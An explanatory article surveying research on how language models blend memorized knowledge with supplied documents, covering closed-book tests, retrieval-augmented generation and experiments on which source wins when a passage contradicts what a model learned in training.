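# How language models mix memorized knowledge with supplied text in one answer

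## The two sources of an answer, training and supplied text

A language model is a program that continues text one small piece at a time. When a user supplies documents with a question, the answer can draw on both those documents and what the model learned in training, and nothing in the finished text separates the two. In *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, four sentences saying that the Boeing 717 is a jet airliner, has two engines, is a twinjet, and has two columns of seats. Their request was "With this information, tell me about Boeing 717." GPT-4o rewrote the four sentences as a short paragraph and added that the aircraft can carry up to 117 passengers, although none of the sentences gave a passenger capacity.

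A 717 with a single class of seats does normally hold 117 people, and GPT-4o almost certainly learned this figure in training. The answer doesn't indicate that source, because of how a model generates text.

### One probability distribution per token

Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns input tokens into output. Small models have hundreds of millions of weights, and large ones have many billions. During training, a program runs the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model better predicts the next token. Whatever the model retains from the text is spread across its weights. It doesn't store the text itself, a list of facts, or pointers to the source documents.

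Context is all the text the model receives for one answer: the instructions, the question, any retrieved documents, results from tools such as web search, and earlier turns of the conversation. In the Boeing example, the context was four sentences and a request.

To write an answer, the model runs the context through its weights and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one token, often the most probable, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, write one such step as

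p_θ(yᵢ | x, z, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

which is the probability of the next token yᵢ, given the question x, a supplied passage z and the answer so far, under the weights θ. All of these feed a single calculation, and its result is one number per token in the vocabulary. There is no second column for where the number came from. GPT-4o produced "two engines" and "117" by the same procedure. And because the answer so far is part of the input, once "117" is on the page every later token can depend on it just as it can depend on the supplied sentences.

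### Parametric memory and the closed-book test

Parametric memory is what a model can state from its trained weights alone. The test for it is to ask a question without supplying any documents, and the model's output is called the closed-book answer. The name goes back to *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, in which Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) compared the model to a student taking an exam without the textbook. They trained versions of Google's T5 model to answer questions from the question alone. On Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, the smallest version (220 million weights) got 25.9% right and the largest (11 billion) got 32.6%.

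The closed-book test does measure knowledge that a model stored in its weights during training. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) compared models trained on anonymized text with models of the same size trained on ordinary text. At 1.7 billion weights, the model trained on ordinary text scored 34.7% closed-book on LAMA, a test of factual recall, and the one trained on anonymized text scored 3.9%. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) used nanochat, a family of small models with a fully public training corpus, and sorted questions by whether the corpus contained the answer. A 1.9-billion-weight model answered 19.6% of the Natural Questions items correctly when the corpus contained the answer and 0.8% when it did not.

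The model had trained on a corpus that contained the answers, but it still missed four out of five in the closed-book test. Frequency explains part of this. Closed-book accuracy was more than twice as high for answers that appeared in more than fifty documents as for answers that appeared in one to five. So a fact can appear in the training text without being in parametric memory, at least as the closed-book test measures it.

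A wrong closed-book answer does not show that the weights lack the fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested this on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. For each fact, they gave the model the article's text up to the point where the answer would come, then either let it finish the sentence or asked it the question there. They counted the fact as encoded if the model was right in more than half of its gradable attempts on either task. Then they asked about the same fact without the lead-in, in both directions. For example, a model may correctly answer where Oasis played their first gig but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

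GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, but for about a quarter to a third of all facts, they failed at least one of the four ordinary questions when answering directly, without intermediate reasoning. Direct recall was worse for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from little-read Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from popular ones, but it could directly recall only 63.3% of the obscure facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

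Calderon and colleagues found that, across 104 statistical tests, plain rewording of the question had no significant effect on the distribution of scores. Rewording could still have changed the results for individual facts, because a comparison of distributions would not reveal changes that cancelled out. The direction of the question, the obscurity of the fact and whether the model could reason first all made a difference.

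*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) partly explains this through token probabilities. The right answer can have a small but real probability, and software that always takes the most probable token will never output it. Some apparent errors also come from the grading. When Roberts and colleagues read 150 answers that the automatic scorer had marked wrong, only 62% were actually wrong. The rest were phrased differently from the answer key, missing from it, or replies to questions that nobody could answer without knowing the relevant date or article.

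The closed-book test probably undercounts what memory contributes to answers written from documents. A correct closed-book answer is decent evidence that the model could have supplied the fact itself, but a wrong one is only weak evidence that it could not. A retrieved document on the right topic resembles the lead-in that Calderon and colleagues used, and may help the model recall a fact that it missed when given only the question.

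### Retrieval-augmented generation

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means fetching documents for a question and placing them in the context before the model answers. Lewis and colleagues, who named the method, cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and turned each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. They turned the question into a vector too, fetched the few passages that matched it best, and joined each one to the question as input for BART, a model with 400 million weights. They called BART's weights the parametric memory and the collection of passages the non-parametric memory.

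One attraction of retrieval was that people would be able to see where answers came from. Roberts and colleagues had conceded that their closed-book models store knowledge "in an inexplicable way", whereas systems that look things up typically give some indication of what they looked at. Lewis and colleagues made the same case for RAG. Its external memory is ordinary text, so people can read what the system fetched and change what it has access to by editing the collection. The researchers tested this by swapping copies of Wikipedia and asking about 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. The system correctly named 70% of the 2016 holders with a 2016 copy and 68% of the 2018 holders with a 2018 copy. With the copy from the wrong year, the figures fell to 12% and 4%. The answers in this test clearly followed the documents, which helps explain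 why someone would treat the fetched passages as the origin of the answer.

But the same experiments also showed the system using parametric memory. On Natural Questions, it answered correctly 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the correct answer. A system that could only copy text from the passages would have gotten none of those questions right. Some of the correct answers may have come from clues in the passages rather than from memory.

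The evidence is more direct in the other case, where Lewis and colleagues had the system write a quiz question about Ernest Hemingway. It named two of his novels, *The Sun Also Rises* and *A Farewell to Arms*. One version of the system made a separate prediction from each passage and then mixed the predictions token by token, so the researchers could calculate how much each passage counted for each token. At the start of each title, the passage that mentioned the novel dominated. After the first token, the weighting evened out across the passages, which suggests that the model would have completed the title whichever passage it was given. When the researchers gave a BART model without retrieval the opening words "The Sun", it also completed the title.

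Most current RAG systems put all the passages into one context and lack even this tally. The tally could divide credit among the passages, but it could not assign any to the model's weights. Context attribution, the family of methods that score supplied passages for their influence on an answer, has the same limit. RAG systems are designed to mix the two sources. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes the generation step as one "with both internal and external knowledge".

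### Four cases, and what blending is

A fact in an answer can be in the context, in the model's parametric memory, in both, or in neither.

| Case | In the context | In parametric memory | Example in an answer about the Boeing 717 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context only | Yes | No | The seat count from an airline's unpublished memo, supplied with the question |
| Memory only | No | Yes | "Up to 117 passengers" in GPT-4o's answer |
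| Overlap | Yes | Yes | The two engines, which the supplied sentences mention and which a large model can state unaided |
| Neither | No | No | Three full flights carry 351 people (inferred), or a made-up fuel figure (invented) |

A reader who has the documents can check whether a statement appears in them, but not whether the model also knew it from training. If the statement isn't in the documents, the reader can't tell whether the model remembered it or made it up. The method of Tao and colleagues has the same limits. They split each answer into single-fact sentences and used a program to score whether the context entails each one. They called sentences scoring above 0.5 contextual and the rest parametric. This is a reasonable convention, but "contextual" then includes facts the model could have stated without the documents, and "parametric" includes anything it made up.

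Overlap, where a fact is in both the training data and the supplied text, is the hardest case to study because the fact would look the same in the answer whichever source produced it. Gu and colleagues found a hint that memory still plays a part. When they gave their 1.9-billion-weight model a passage containing the answer, it was right on 73.6% of questions whose answers also appeared in its training corpus and on 68.8% of the others. The gap is modest, and it could also arise because questions about widely covered facts are easier.

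Blending is drawing on both parametric memory and the context in one answer without marking which part came from which. GPT-4o's paragraph on the 717 is a blended answer. Blending differs from hallucination, the usual word for fluent statements that are false or made up, because a blended answer may be entirely true. The paragraph's capacity figure is correct for a single-class cabin, though "up to" is questionable because the type can seat as many as 134. Neither figure appears in the supplied sentences, so a reader who took the paragraph for a summary of them would be mistaken about the source even if the number were perfect. A model can also hallucinate without blending, for example by inventing a date when it has been given no documents.

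Tao and colleagues measured source and truth separately. After sorting the sentences by source, they checked the parametric ones with FActScore, which here compared statements with Wikipedia. A true statement missing from Wikipedia would therefore count against the model. The prompt "With this information, tell me about" allows additions, so GPT-4o did not violate the instruction by mentioning the 117 passengers. All nine models they tested made such additions, which accounted for about a third of the sentences when the context was long. When the researchers instead asked for an answer "using the provided context only", on a sample of 20 topics, the answers contained very little parametric content.

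Knowledge conflict falls outside the four cases because the table sorts one statement at a time and a conflict involves two. The context contains one answer to a question, and the model's closed-book answer is different. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, calls this context-memory conflict and distinguishes it from intra-memory conflict, where contradictory versions of a fact in the training text ended up in the weights. If the supplied sentences had put the capacity of the 717 at 90, "90" would appear only in the context and "117" only in memory, and the model would have to give one of them, or both. The actual sentences gave no capacity, so there was no conflict. Conflicts are convenient for experimenters because an answer of 90 or 117 shows which source it came from.

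## Which source wins when a document contradicts the model

To create a knowledge conflict, an experimenter gets a model's closed-book answer (its answer without any supplied text), writes a passage that contradicts it, and asks again with the passage in the context. The second reply may match neither source. If the closed-book answer is that the Boeing 717 has 117 seats and the passage gives 90, the model might reply 134 or decline to give a number, and the experimenter has to decide how to count that reply.

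Since 2021, researchers have run many experiments in which a supplied passage contradicts what the model memorized, and the results vary widely. In one experiment, models kept the memorized answer for up to three quarters of the questions. In another, a model followed the contradicting sentence 99% of the time. The experiments used different models, but they also used different passages and question wording, which strongly affect the results.

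### How researchers build a conflict

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) developed a careful version of the procedure in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*. They tested eight models, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4, on two sets of questions. PopQA has about 14,000 questions about people, places and creative works, drawn from the Wikidata database. StrategyQA has true-or-false questions that take several steps of reasoning.

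Each model first answered without documents and wrote a paragraph of background to support its answer. The researchers dropped questions that a model declined to answer but kept wrong answers, because those also come from the model's weights. They then replaced each remaining answer with another of the same type. If a model had named Demis Hassabis as chief scientist of Google DeepMind, for example, the new answer might be Jeff Dean. ChatGPT then wrote a passage supporting the new answer.

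The researchers then required a program that judges whether one text implies another to confirm that each passage supported its answer. The program was right on 99% of the 200 examples they read themselves. They also gave each model the background paragraph it had written and asked the question again. If the answer changed, they dropped the question, because the model had no firm answer to begin with. On PopQA, the answer changed for 2.3% of questions with Llama 2 70B and 16.6% with Vicuna-33B.

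On the remaining questions, the model's memory clearly disagreed with the passage. The researchers put the passage in the context, asked each question again, and had the model choose among the memorized answer, the passage's answer, and "uncertain".

The usual summary of such an experiment is the memorization ratio, as Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, define it:

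M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of questions on which the model still gives its original answer, and p_s is the share on which it gives the substitute from the passage. The ratio leaves out replies that match neither. A ratio of 50% could therefore come from a model that splits evenly between the two sources, or from one that gives some third answer nine times out of ten and splits the rest evenly. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that a ratio near zero can mean either that the model follows documents or that it never knew the original answer. An experiment without a closed-book step can't distinguish the two.

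### Conflicts between documents and inside memory

A 2024 survey by Xu and colleagues, which *MillStone* (2025) summarizes, lists three kinds of conflict. Two are the context-memory and intra-memory conflicts that Augenstein distinguishes. The third is inter-context conflict, in which two pieces of supplied text contradict each other, as when a search returns an outdated page beside a current one. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) notes that experimenters can steer a context-memory conflict by changing the context, but have much less control over an intra-memory conflict, which lies within the weights.

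The kinds of conflict overlap in practice. When two retrieved pages disagree, one may also match what the model remembers, and memory can then influence which page it follows. The order of the evidence matters too. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) tested seven models on 5,781 examples of contradictory supplied text and found a consistent bias toward the earlier evidence. According to *MillStone*, larger models favored the later evidence in ConflictBank, a set of 533,000 claims paired with evidence. Xie and colleagues found both biases when they gave each model one passage supporting its memorized answer and another contradicting it. Llama 2 7B favored whichever passage it read last, with a memorization ratio of 33.3% when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when the contradicting one did. ChatGPT slightly favored the first passage, with ratios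 of 46.7% and 40.1%.

The same problem occurs in AI agents, which store notes about a user separately from instructions for doing tasks. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) classifies contradictions between the two as a special case of inter-context conflict, since both end up in the prompt.

### Swapped names and fluent passages

Longpre and colleagues tested versions of T5 that they had trained further to answer questions from one retrieved passage. To create conflicts, they replaced every mention of the answer in a passage with another name of the same type. In one altered passage on the First World War, the United States declared war on Taiwan, but the model still answered Germany when asked whom the US fought.

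On the swapped passages, models trained on Natural Questions gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and models trained on NewsQA, which asks about news articles, did so up to 75% of the time. The Natural Questions models rarely gave the substitute more than half the time. Many of their other replies matched neither answer, even though the test included only questions the model had answered correctly with the unaltered passage. A swapped name could disrupt a model's reading of the passage without causing it to answer from memory. The memorization ratio also rose as models grew from 60 million to 11 billion weights.

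This experiment is weaker evidence that language models stick to what they learned than years of citations suggest. Longpre and colleagues inferred the memorized answer from a correct reply to the original passage, rather than asking the question without a passage. The models also gave the original answer most often on questions they had seen during the extra training, or on similar ones, so some of the "memory" was quite recent and specific to the test.

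Training probably also affects which source wins. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) used the same kind of swap, but with a model trained to read many passages at once. The model's memorization ratio was under 3.6% on Natural Questions and under 8.5% on TriviaQA. The ratio rose when the retrieved passages contained the answer less often, perhaps because a model trained on unhelpful passages learns to rely on memory instead.

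All the models that Xie and colleagues tested were fairly resistant to swapped names, and ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 were the most resistant. The researchers blamed the edited passages, because replacing a name leaves the text around it unchanged. One passage said that London, "USA's capital", has the Washington Monument. The rest of the sentence still points to Washington, and ChatGPT gave that answer although it was told to rely on the passage.

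With the passages that ChatGPT had written from scratch, the same models mostly changed their answers. One such passage claimed that Néma, a town in Mauritania, is the capital of the Kingdom of France, citing an official government website and the royal palace. When the context contained two such passages and none supporting the model's original answer, the memorization ratio on PopQA ranged from 1.7% to 15.8%, and it was under 5% for six of the eight models. The models and questions were the same for both kinds of passage, so the text must have caused the difference. This is stronger evidence for the effect of the text than any comparison between Xie's results and Longpre's.

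*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) summarizes the disagreement as 47% of answers coming from memory in Longpre's study and 96% following the passage in Xie's. The 96% fits the ratios above, which imply that among replies that gave either the memorized answer or the passage's answer, 84% to 98% gave the passage's. The 47% matches neither of the main results in Longpre's study, and an average over models trained so differently would not mean much.

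The fluent passages were more coherent, detailed and insistent than the swapped ones. In a separate test, ChatGPT saw one passage supporting its memorized answer and one contradicting it. It chose the contradicting answer 56.7% of the time when both passages were whole, but only 18.8% of the time when Xie and colleagues cut the contradicting passage down to the bare answer. Cutting the supporting passage the same way made almost no difference, so ChatGPT needed an argument only to give up its memorized answer.

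When the context contains passages supporting both the memorized answer and a contradictory one, Xie and colleagues say that models show confirmation bias, the human tendency to favor evidence for what one already thinks. The label fits some of their results better than others. With one passage on each side, a reader with no prior view would pick each answer half the time, but ChatGPT's share of memorized answers was only 43.0%. The evidence for bias is stronger with two passages on each side, where all eight models were above half, from 53.9% for PaLM 2 to 75.7% for Vicuna-33B. GPT-4 kept the memorized answer in about half the cases even when two passages contradicted it and only one supported it. Its share reached 80% for the most popular subjects.

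### Real documents and wrong memories

In both of these studies most of the planted text was false, and the model's own answer was often correct. But people usually connect a model to documents to correct or update it. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, therefore collected questions that a model got wrong without supplied text and gave it a genuine passage with the right answer. For example, one model answered malaria when asked which disease Tesla contracted in 1873, and the passage said cholera.

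Across six question sets, the three models in the main analysis (Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B) kept their wrong remembered answer in 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. On average, Llama 2 7B switched to the correct answer 77.0% of the time and to another wrong answer 21.3% of the time, so most of its errors came from misreading the document rather than repeating the remembered answer.

These low figures are partly due to how Kortukov and colleagues chose the questions. A model's wrong answers are often guesses, which should be easy to change. Jeripity Venkata found this pattern in Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. When the prompt stated the model's closed-book answer and then contradicted it, Llama followed the contradiction 83.0% of the time if its own answer had been wrong and 56.6% if it had been right. The other four models showed no significant difference.

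Kortukov and colleagues found that when a model kept its wrong answer despite a contradicting passage, the passage often mentioned that answer. For example, without documents, one model answered Beyoncé when asked who the main performer was at a Super Bowl halftime show. It gave the same answer when supplied with a passage that named Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest. When Llama 2 7B kept its remembered answer, that answer appeared in the passage 32% to 88% of the time, depending on the question set, compared with 5% to 28% across all conflicts. Having the remembered answer in the passage made a model 1 to 11 percentage points more likely to keep it, and the difference was statistically significant for all three models on all six question sets.

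The researchers then altered the passages to test whether the mention was the cause. Blanking out the first token of the remembered answer lowered the share of retained answers by at most 1.8 points, and most of the replies that changed became other wrong answers. Adding the remembered answer after the passage, behind the words "Unrelated text:", had a larger effect. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the share of cases in which Llama 2 7B kept its remembered answer rose from 0.4% to 12.0%. Some of that rise could be ordinary distraction, because a model might repeat a plausible name placed next to the question even if it would not have produced that name from memory. Still, the experiment shows that a document can contradict a model's memory and also reinforce it by mentioning the remembered answer in another role.

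The type of question also matters. In *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested six models in ten languages. When a model's closed-book answer was correct and a passage in the same language contradicted it, the models kept their answer 13.4% of the time on PopQA and 28.4% on StrategyQA. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to reasoning, which seems to make a remembered conclusion harder to displace. Some of the gap may come from StrategyQA's true-or-false format, since a model guessing at random would repeat its old answer half the time. On PopQA, the models kept their answers more often in Chinese (16.4%) than in Afrikaans (10.7%).

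### The same conflict under different instructions

Jeripity Venkata argues that much of the literature disagrees because researchers have compared three different situations: the model only sees a document, the model has already given its own answer when the document arrives, or the task specifies which source should win. To test this, Jeripity Venkata took 450 PopQA questions and made 9,970 calls to five models, two with open weights (DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick) and three commercial models with private weights (GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6).

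The contradicting text was a single sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter," when the film's director was Gus Trikonis. Each model answered the question first without any context and then with the sentence supplied. In another version, the conversation included the model's first answer as its earlier turn, and the user then wrote "New source disagrees" before giving the sentence and repeating the question.

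For 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata also varied the instruction. One prompt told the model to answer only from the document, without prior knowledge. The other told it to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. This follows earlier work by Sun and colleagues on tasks that tell the model which source to use. The table gives the share of replies that followed the contradicting sentence.

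| Model | Sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed nearly every sentence when it was shown alone, but 85.1% after the model had already given its own answer. DeepSeek V3 dropped much further, and in 25.5% of those conversations it gave neither its own answer nor the sentence's, far more often than any other model. For Claude and GPT-5.5, most of the drop appeared only when the model's answer was in an earlier turn. When a single message contained "You said" followed by the model's answer, GPT-5.5 still followed the sentence 98.2%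 of the time and Claude 94.2%. The same kind of message lowered the two open models more, DeepSeek to 80.2% and Llama to 70.0%.

Jeripity Venkata says that only the conversation's structure changed between these versions. But the longer version also announced that a new source disagreed, which the single message did not. That announcement alone could make a model more careful, so the earlier answer may not have caused the entire drop.

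A subject's popularity had a clear effect once a model had given its own answer. Jeripity Venkata split the questions into three groups of 150 by the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views. Claude followed the contradiction on 95.3% of the obscure subjects and 71.7% of the popular ones, and Llama on 84.6% and 53.8%. Gemini hardly changed, at 96.0% and 94.5%. In a regression for each model, a one-unit increase in the logarithm of page views lowered the odds of following the document by 31% to 40%, although the result for Gemini was fragile. When the model saw the contradicting sentence without answering first, popularity made little difference except for Llama.

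Models also answer questions about popular facts correctly more often. Without documents, Claude answered only 52.0% of the questions correctly, and GPT-5.5 62.0%. On the obscure questions, a model that switched to the planted answer was often replacing a wrong answer. Jeripity Venkata's main regressions don't control for whether the model answered correctly without documents, so they don't show whether page views have a separate effect.

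Telling the models not to use the document had the largest effect. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini went from always following the document to following it in 6% to 12% of cases, while Llama and DeepSeek still gave its answer more than half the time. Models were again harder to mislead about popular subjects. Claude followed the document for 11.8% of obscure subjects and for none of the popular ones.

The experiment is useful because it uses recent models and reports each condition for the same questions, but several limits make its results harder to generalize. It is the work of one independent author. The test supplied only a single bare sentence, which doesn't resemble a retrieved page, and PopQA leans heavily toward creative works such as films and books. Some of the planted facts were absurd, including one that made an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE the father of the American politician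 Rand Paul. Scoring matched strings of at least six characters, so it could miss a short surname.

The write-up also has errors. According to the discussion, GPT-5.5 followed the document 94.6% of the time on well-known facts, but in the results that figure is for obscure facts, and the figure for well-known ones is 71.0%. In the reference list, one of the studies contrasted with Xie's has a different author and title but the same identifier as Xie's paper. The paper attributes the gap between Longpre's and Xie's results to fluent passages being more coherent than swapped ones, but it never tests this explanation and relies on Xie's own comparison.

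### London as the capital of Poland

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) used a much simpler experiment that let them vary one thing at a time. They told models that the capital of Poland is London, then asked for the capital of Poland. Pairing every country with every other country's capital gave 62,992 prompts. They tested GPT-2, an early OpenAI series, and Pythia, whose public training corpus let them count how often each country and city appeared in its 210 million documents.

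The more often a country appeared in the training data, the more often the model gave its real capital. Models were also less likely to repeat a planted false capital when it was a common city such as Beijing than when it was a rare one such as Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. Larger models, up to 2.8 billion weights, gave the real capital more often, first for common countries and then for rarer ones. Yu and colleagues also looked for the parts of the network that push toward one answer or the other.

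Fouilhé, Asher and Muller repeated this in *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) on 31 open models with 124 million to 32 billion weights, including newer families such as Alibaba's Qwen3 and Mistral's Ministral-3. They built 47,299 prompts about capitals and smaller sets of questions about athletes, authors, company founders, company headquarters and official languages.

Across all the models, model size had a rank correlation of +0.53 with the share of memorized answers, so larger models tended to keep what they had learned. This is partly because larger models know more. When Fouilhé and colleagues asked the questions without any conflict, Pythia's score rose from 13% for the smallest version to 53% for the largest. GPT-2 and Pythia models up to 2.8 billion weights named no book authors correctly. They appeared to follow the context on those questions because they had no memorized answer to give,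 which is the weakness in the memorization ratio described above. The conflict was more genuine for capitals and official languages, where models above about a billion weights usually knew the answer.

Larger models can be more likely than smaller ones to adopt a document's answer, as Si and colleagues found with GPT-3 in work cited by Kortukov and colleagues.

A country's frequency in the training data predicted which source would win less reliably than Yu and colleagues had found. It had a clear effect in 17 of the 31 models, but none in Qwen3-14B or Qwen3-32B. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that these two models may have trained on so much text that they memorized even rarely mentioned countries well. But Qwen's training data is private, so the researchers estimated frequency from general word counts, and their estimates may be off.

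Post-training, the additional training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, had large effects on the share of memorized answers, but in no consistent direction. Averaged over the six types of question, it lowered that share by 12.7 points in Qwen3 and raised it by 20.9 points in the instruction-following version of Ministral-3. For questions about book authors, the share moved by about 60 points in opposite directions in the 8-billion-weight models.

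The wording of the question had the largest effect. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false statement the same and changed only how the prompt asked for the capital. Qwen3-14B never gave the real capital in the question-and-answer format that Yu and colleagues used, but it did so 95.0% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". The body of the paper gives this 95-point difference as the effect of phrasing, while the figure in the abstract is up to 80 points. The abstract's figure may come from an appendix that reports swings of 80 points or more for Pythia.

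People use "of course" before something everyone knows, so a model trained on human writing can be expected to complete it with common knowledge. On this reading, the phrase works like a mild version of Jeripity Venkata's instruction to use one's own knowledge. This makes the result less strange, but it still matters because people write prompts without thinking about such cues.

Seemingly irrelevant text can also change which source a model follows. When Fouilhé and colleagues inserted 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question, the share of answers that followed the false statement rose from 29% to 93% in Pythia 2.8B but fell by 38.8 points in one Ministral-3 model. Only one manipulation worked in the same direction in all 31 models. Replacing the bare statement with a fluent passage arguing for it made them follow the context more often, with a median increase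 of 19 points. This supports Xie's explanation on a much broader set of models.

The setup may exaggerate some of these effects. The researchers gave every model plain text to continue, without chat formatting, and limited replies to ten tokens, so models that normally reason before answering could not do so.

### What training contributes

The differences between Qwen3 and Ministral-3 suggest that models learn which source to prefer from their training data and post-training. Jeripity Venkata cites experiments in which repetition, inconsistency and skew in the training corpus affected this preference, and the models relied on memory for facts they held with high confidence and on the context for new ones. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) finds that informative text in the training context shifts learning away from storing facts and toward reading them from the context. A model gains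 less from storing a fact if the context usually supplies it.

That could explain why Longpre's models and the multi-passage models behaved so differently, although nobody has run the training experiment on those systems. The harder problem is training a model to choose well in each case. *What Should Data Teach?* (2026) reports training experiments of up to 100 billion tokens and still lists this as the remaining challenge. A model would need to follow the document when the document should win, keep its own answer when memory should win, and still do both when the wording changes.

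### Whether following a document is a stable property of a model

The rates clearly vary. The same version of Qwen3-14B gave the memorized capital in 0% or 95% of cases, depending on a few words. The apparent authority of the source also changes models' answers, according to work by Mammen and colleagues cited in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026).

In Jeripity Venkata's results, the ranking of models by how often they followed the document also changed with the prompt. Of the five models, DeepSeek V3 followed the contradicting document least often after giving its own answer, but most often when told to ignore the document. Gemini 2.5 Flash looked like the most deferential model in the conversations, but it followed the document only 11.8% of the time when the prompt told it not to.

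Across several studies, fluent passages override a model's memorized answers more often than bare or clumsy ones do, and answers about obscure facts are usually easier to override than answers about famous ones. How often a model follows its documents therefore depends on the passage and the fact as well as the model, so a single figure is informative only alongside the prompt, the kind of passage and how well known the facts were. Someone who wants the figure for their own system would have to measure it there.

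## Ignored and overridden sources, and methods that reduce them

Most experiments on knowledge conflict leave open which source the model should use, so neither the memorized answer nor the document's answer counts as a mistake. When the task specifies the source, answering from the other one is a mistake. Suppose a passage says the Boeing 717 has 90 seats and the model has memorized 117. If the user asks for the seat count according to the passage, 117 is wrong, even though it is the better figure for the real aircraft. If the user warns that the passage is unreliable and asks for the model's own estimate, 90 is wrong.

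Both replies are overrides, meaning the model answered from the source that the user told it not to use. The instruction can be implicit. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract wants that contract's terms, so a summary that substitutes the usual terms for such contracts is also an override.

### Overrides, ignored documents and justified corrections

A model can reply 117 for two other reasons. It may ignore the passage, meaning the passage has no effect on the answer. Or, if the user left the choice of source open, the model may be correcting a wrong document, ideally explicitly, as in "The memo gives 90 seats, but a single-class 717 normally has 117." A bare "117" could have any of the three causes. To tell which, a reader would need to know the instructions, whether the document is right, and what the model would have answered without it.

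*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) is one of the few attempts to count ignored sources directly. It tests agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, and gives them notes stored from earlier work. Despite the "memory" in the title, these notes are context. In 55 test episodes the retrieved notes contained the current value of a fact that the agent needed, but the agent acted on it in only 30, an ignore rate of 45%. An earlier version of the setup had a rate of 53%, a difference that can't be distinguished from noise with 55 episodes. Even agents that had a clean transcript of everything ignored up to half of the facts in episodes that involved several. The notes may also have influenced a few of the failed episodes, since a note can affect what an agent does without the agent acting on the fact in it.

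### One contradiction, five tasks

To measure overrides, an experimenter has to keep the contradiction fixed and change only the instructions. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) did this in *Task Matters* with questions that have at least two defensible answers, each with its own passage. They asked each model, in several wordings, whether each answer was correct, and kept a question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other. The accepted answer counted as the model's memory. Models tend to agree with whatever a yes-or-no question asserts, a bias that the consistency rule reduces but doesn't remove.

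Each question then came with one of three passages. The first supported the remembered answer. The second was a plausible contradiction, usually the real passage supporting the other answer. The third was an implausible contradiction written by GPT-4o. For example, a model's remembered answer might be that boulders from an asteroid impact made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. The plausible contradiction attributes the grooves to the pull of Mars's gravity, and the implausible one to a dance party.

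The five tasks differ in the source they assign:

- Extraction: copy the sentence that answers the question, word for word.
- Document only: answer from the passage and use no outside knowledge.
- Memory only: ignore the passage and answer from the model's own belief.
- Both sources: combine the passage with the model's own knowledge and report both answers if they differ.
- Retrieval: read two passages, one for each answer, and report both.

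Except for extraction, the questions were multiple choice with four options each, and the model wrote an explanation before choosing. Sun and colleagues tested five open models (Mistral-7B and two sizes each of OLMo2 and Qwen2.5), and the 2026 revision added GPT-5.2.

On document-only tasks, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when an implausible passage contradicted its memory than when a passage supported it. Sun and colleagues call this the largest such gap among their models, but the scores in their appendix show larger gaps for Qwen2.5-14B (45.8 points) and Qwen2.5-7B (36.2 points). The GPT-5.2 result still shows that a newer and much stronger model overrides documents.

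On memory-only tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2 when the passage agreed with its memory, 33.7 when the passage plausibly contradicted it, and 71.8 when the contradiction was implausible. Implausible passages therefore did much less harm when the model had to answer from memory than when it had to answer from the document, as one would expect if it discounts unlikely text regardless of instructions. The open models fit this pattern less well. On document-only tasks, Mistral-7B and OLMo2-7B did somewhat better with implausible passages than with plausible ones.

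The memory-only task is somewhat ambiguous, because the prompt tells the model to ignore everything it has received and answer from its own belief, but a convincing passage may have changed that belief. Since the plausible passages came from real sources on contested questions, some of the 55-point fall may be due to persuasion. Persuasion still counts as an override by the definition above, because the model was supposed to set the passage aside, but it is a milder failure than repeating something the model has no reason to accept.

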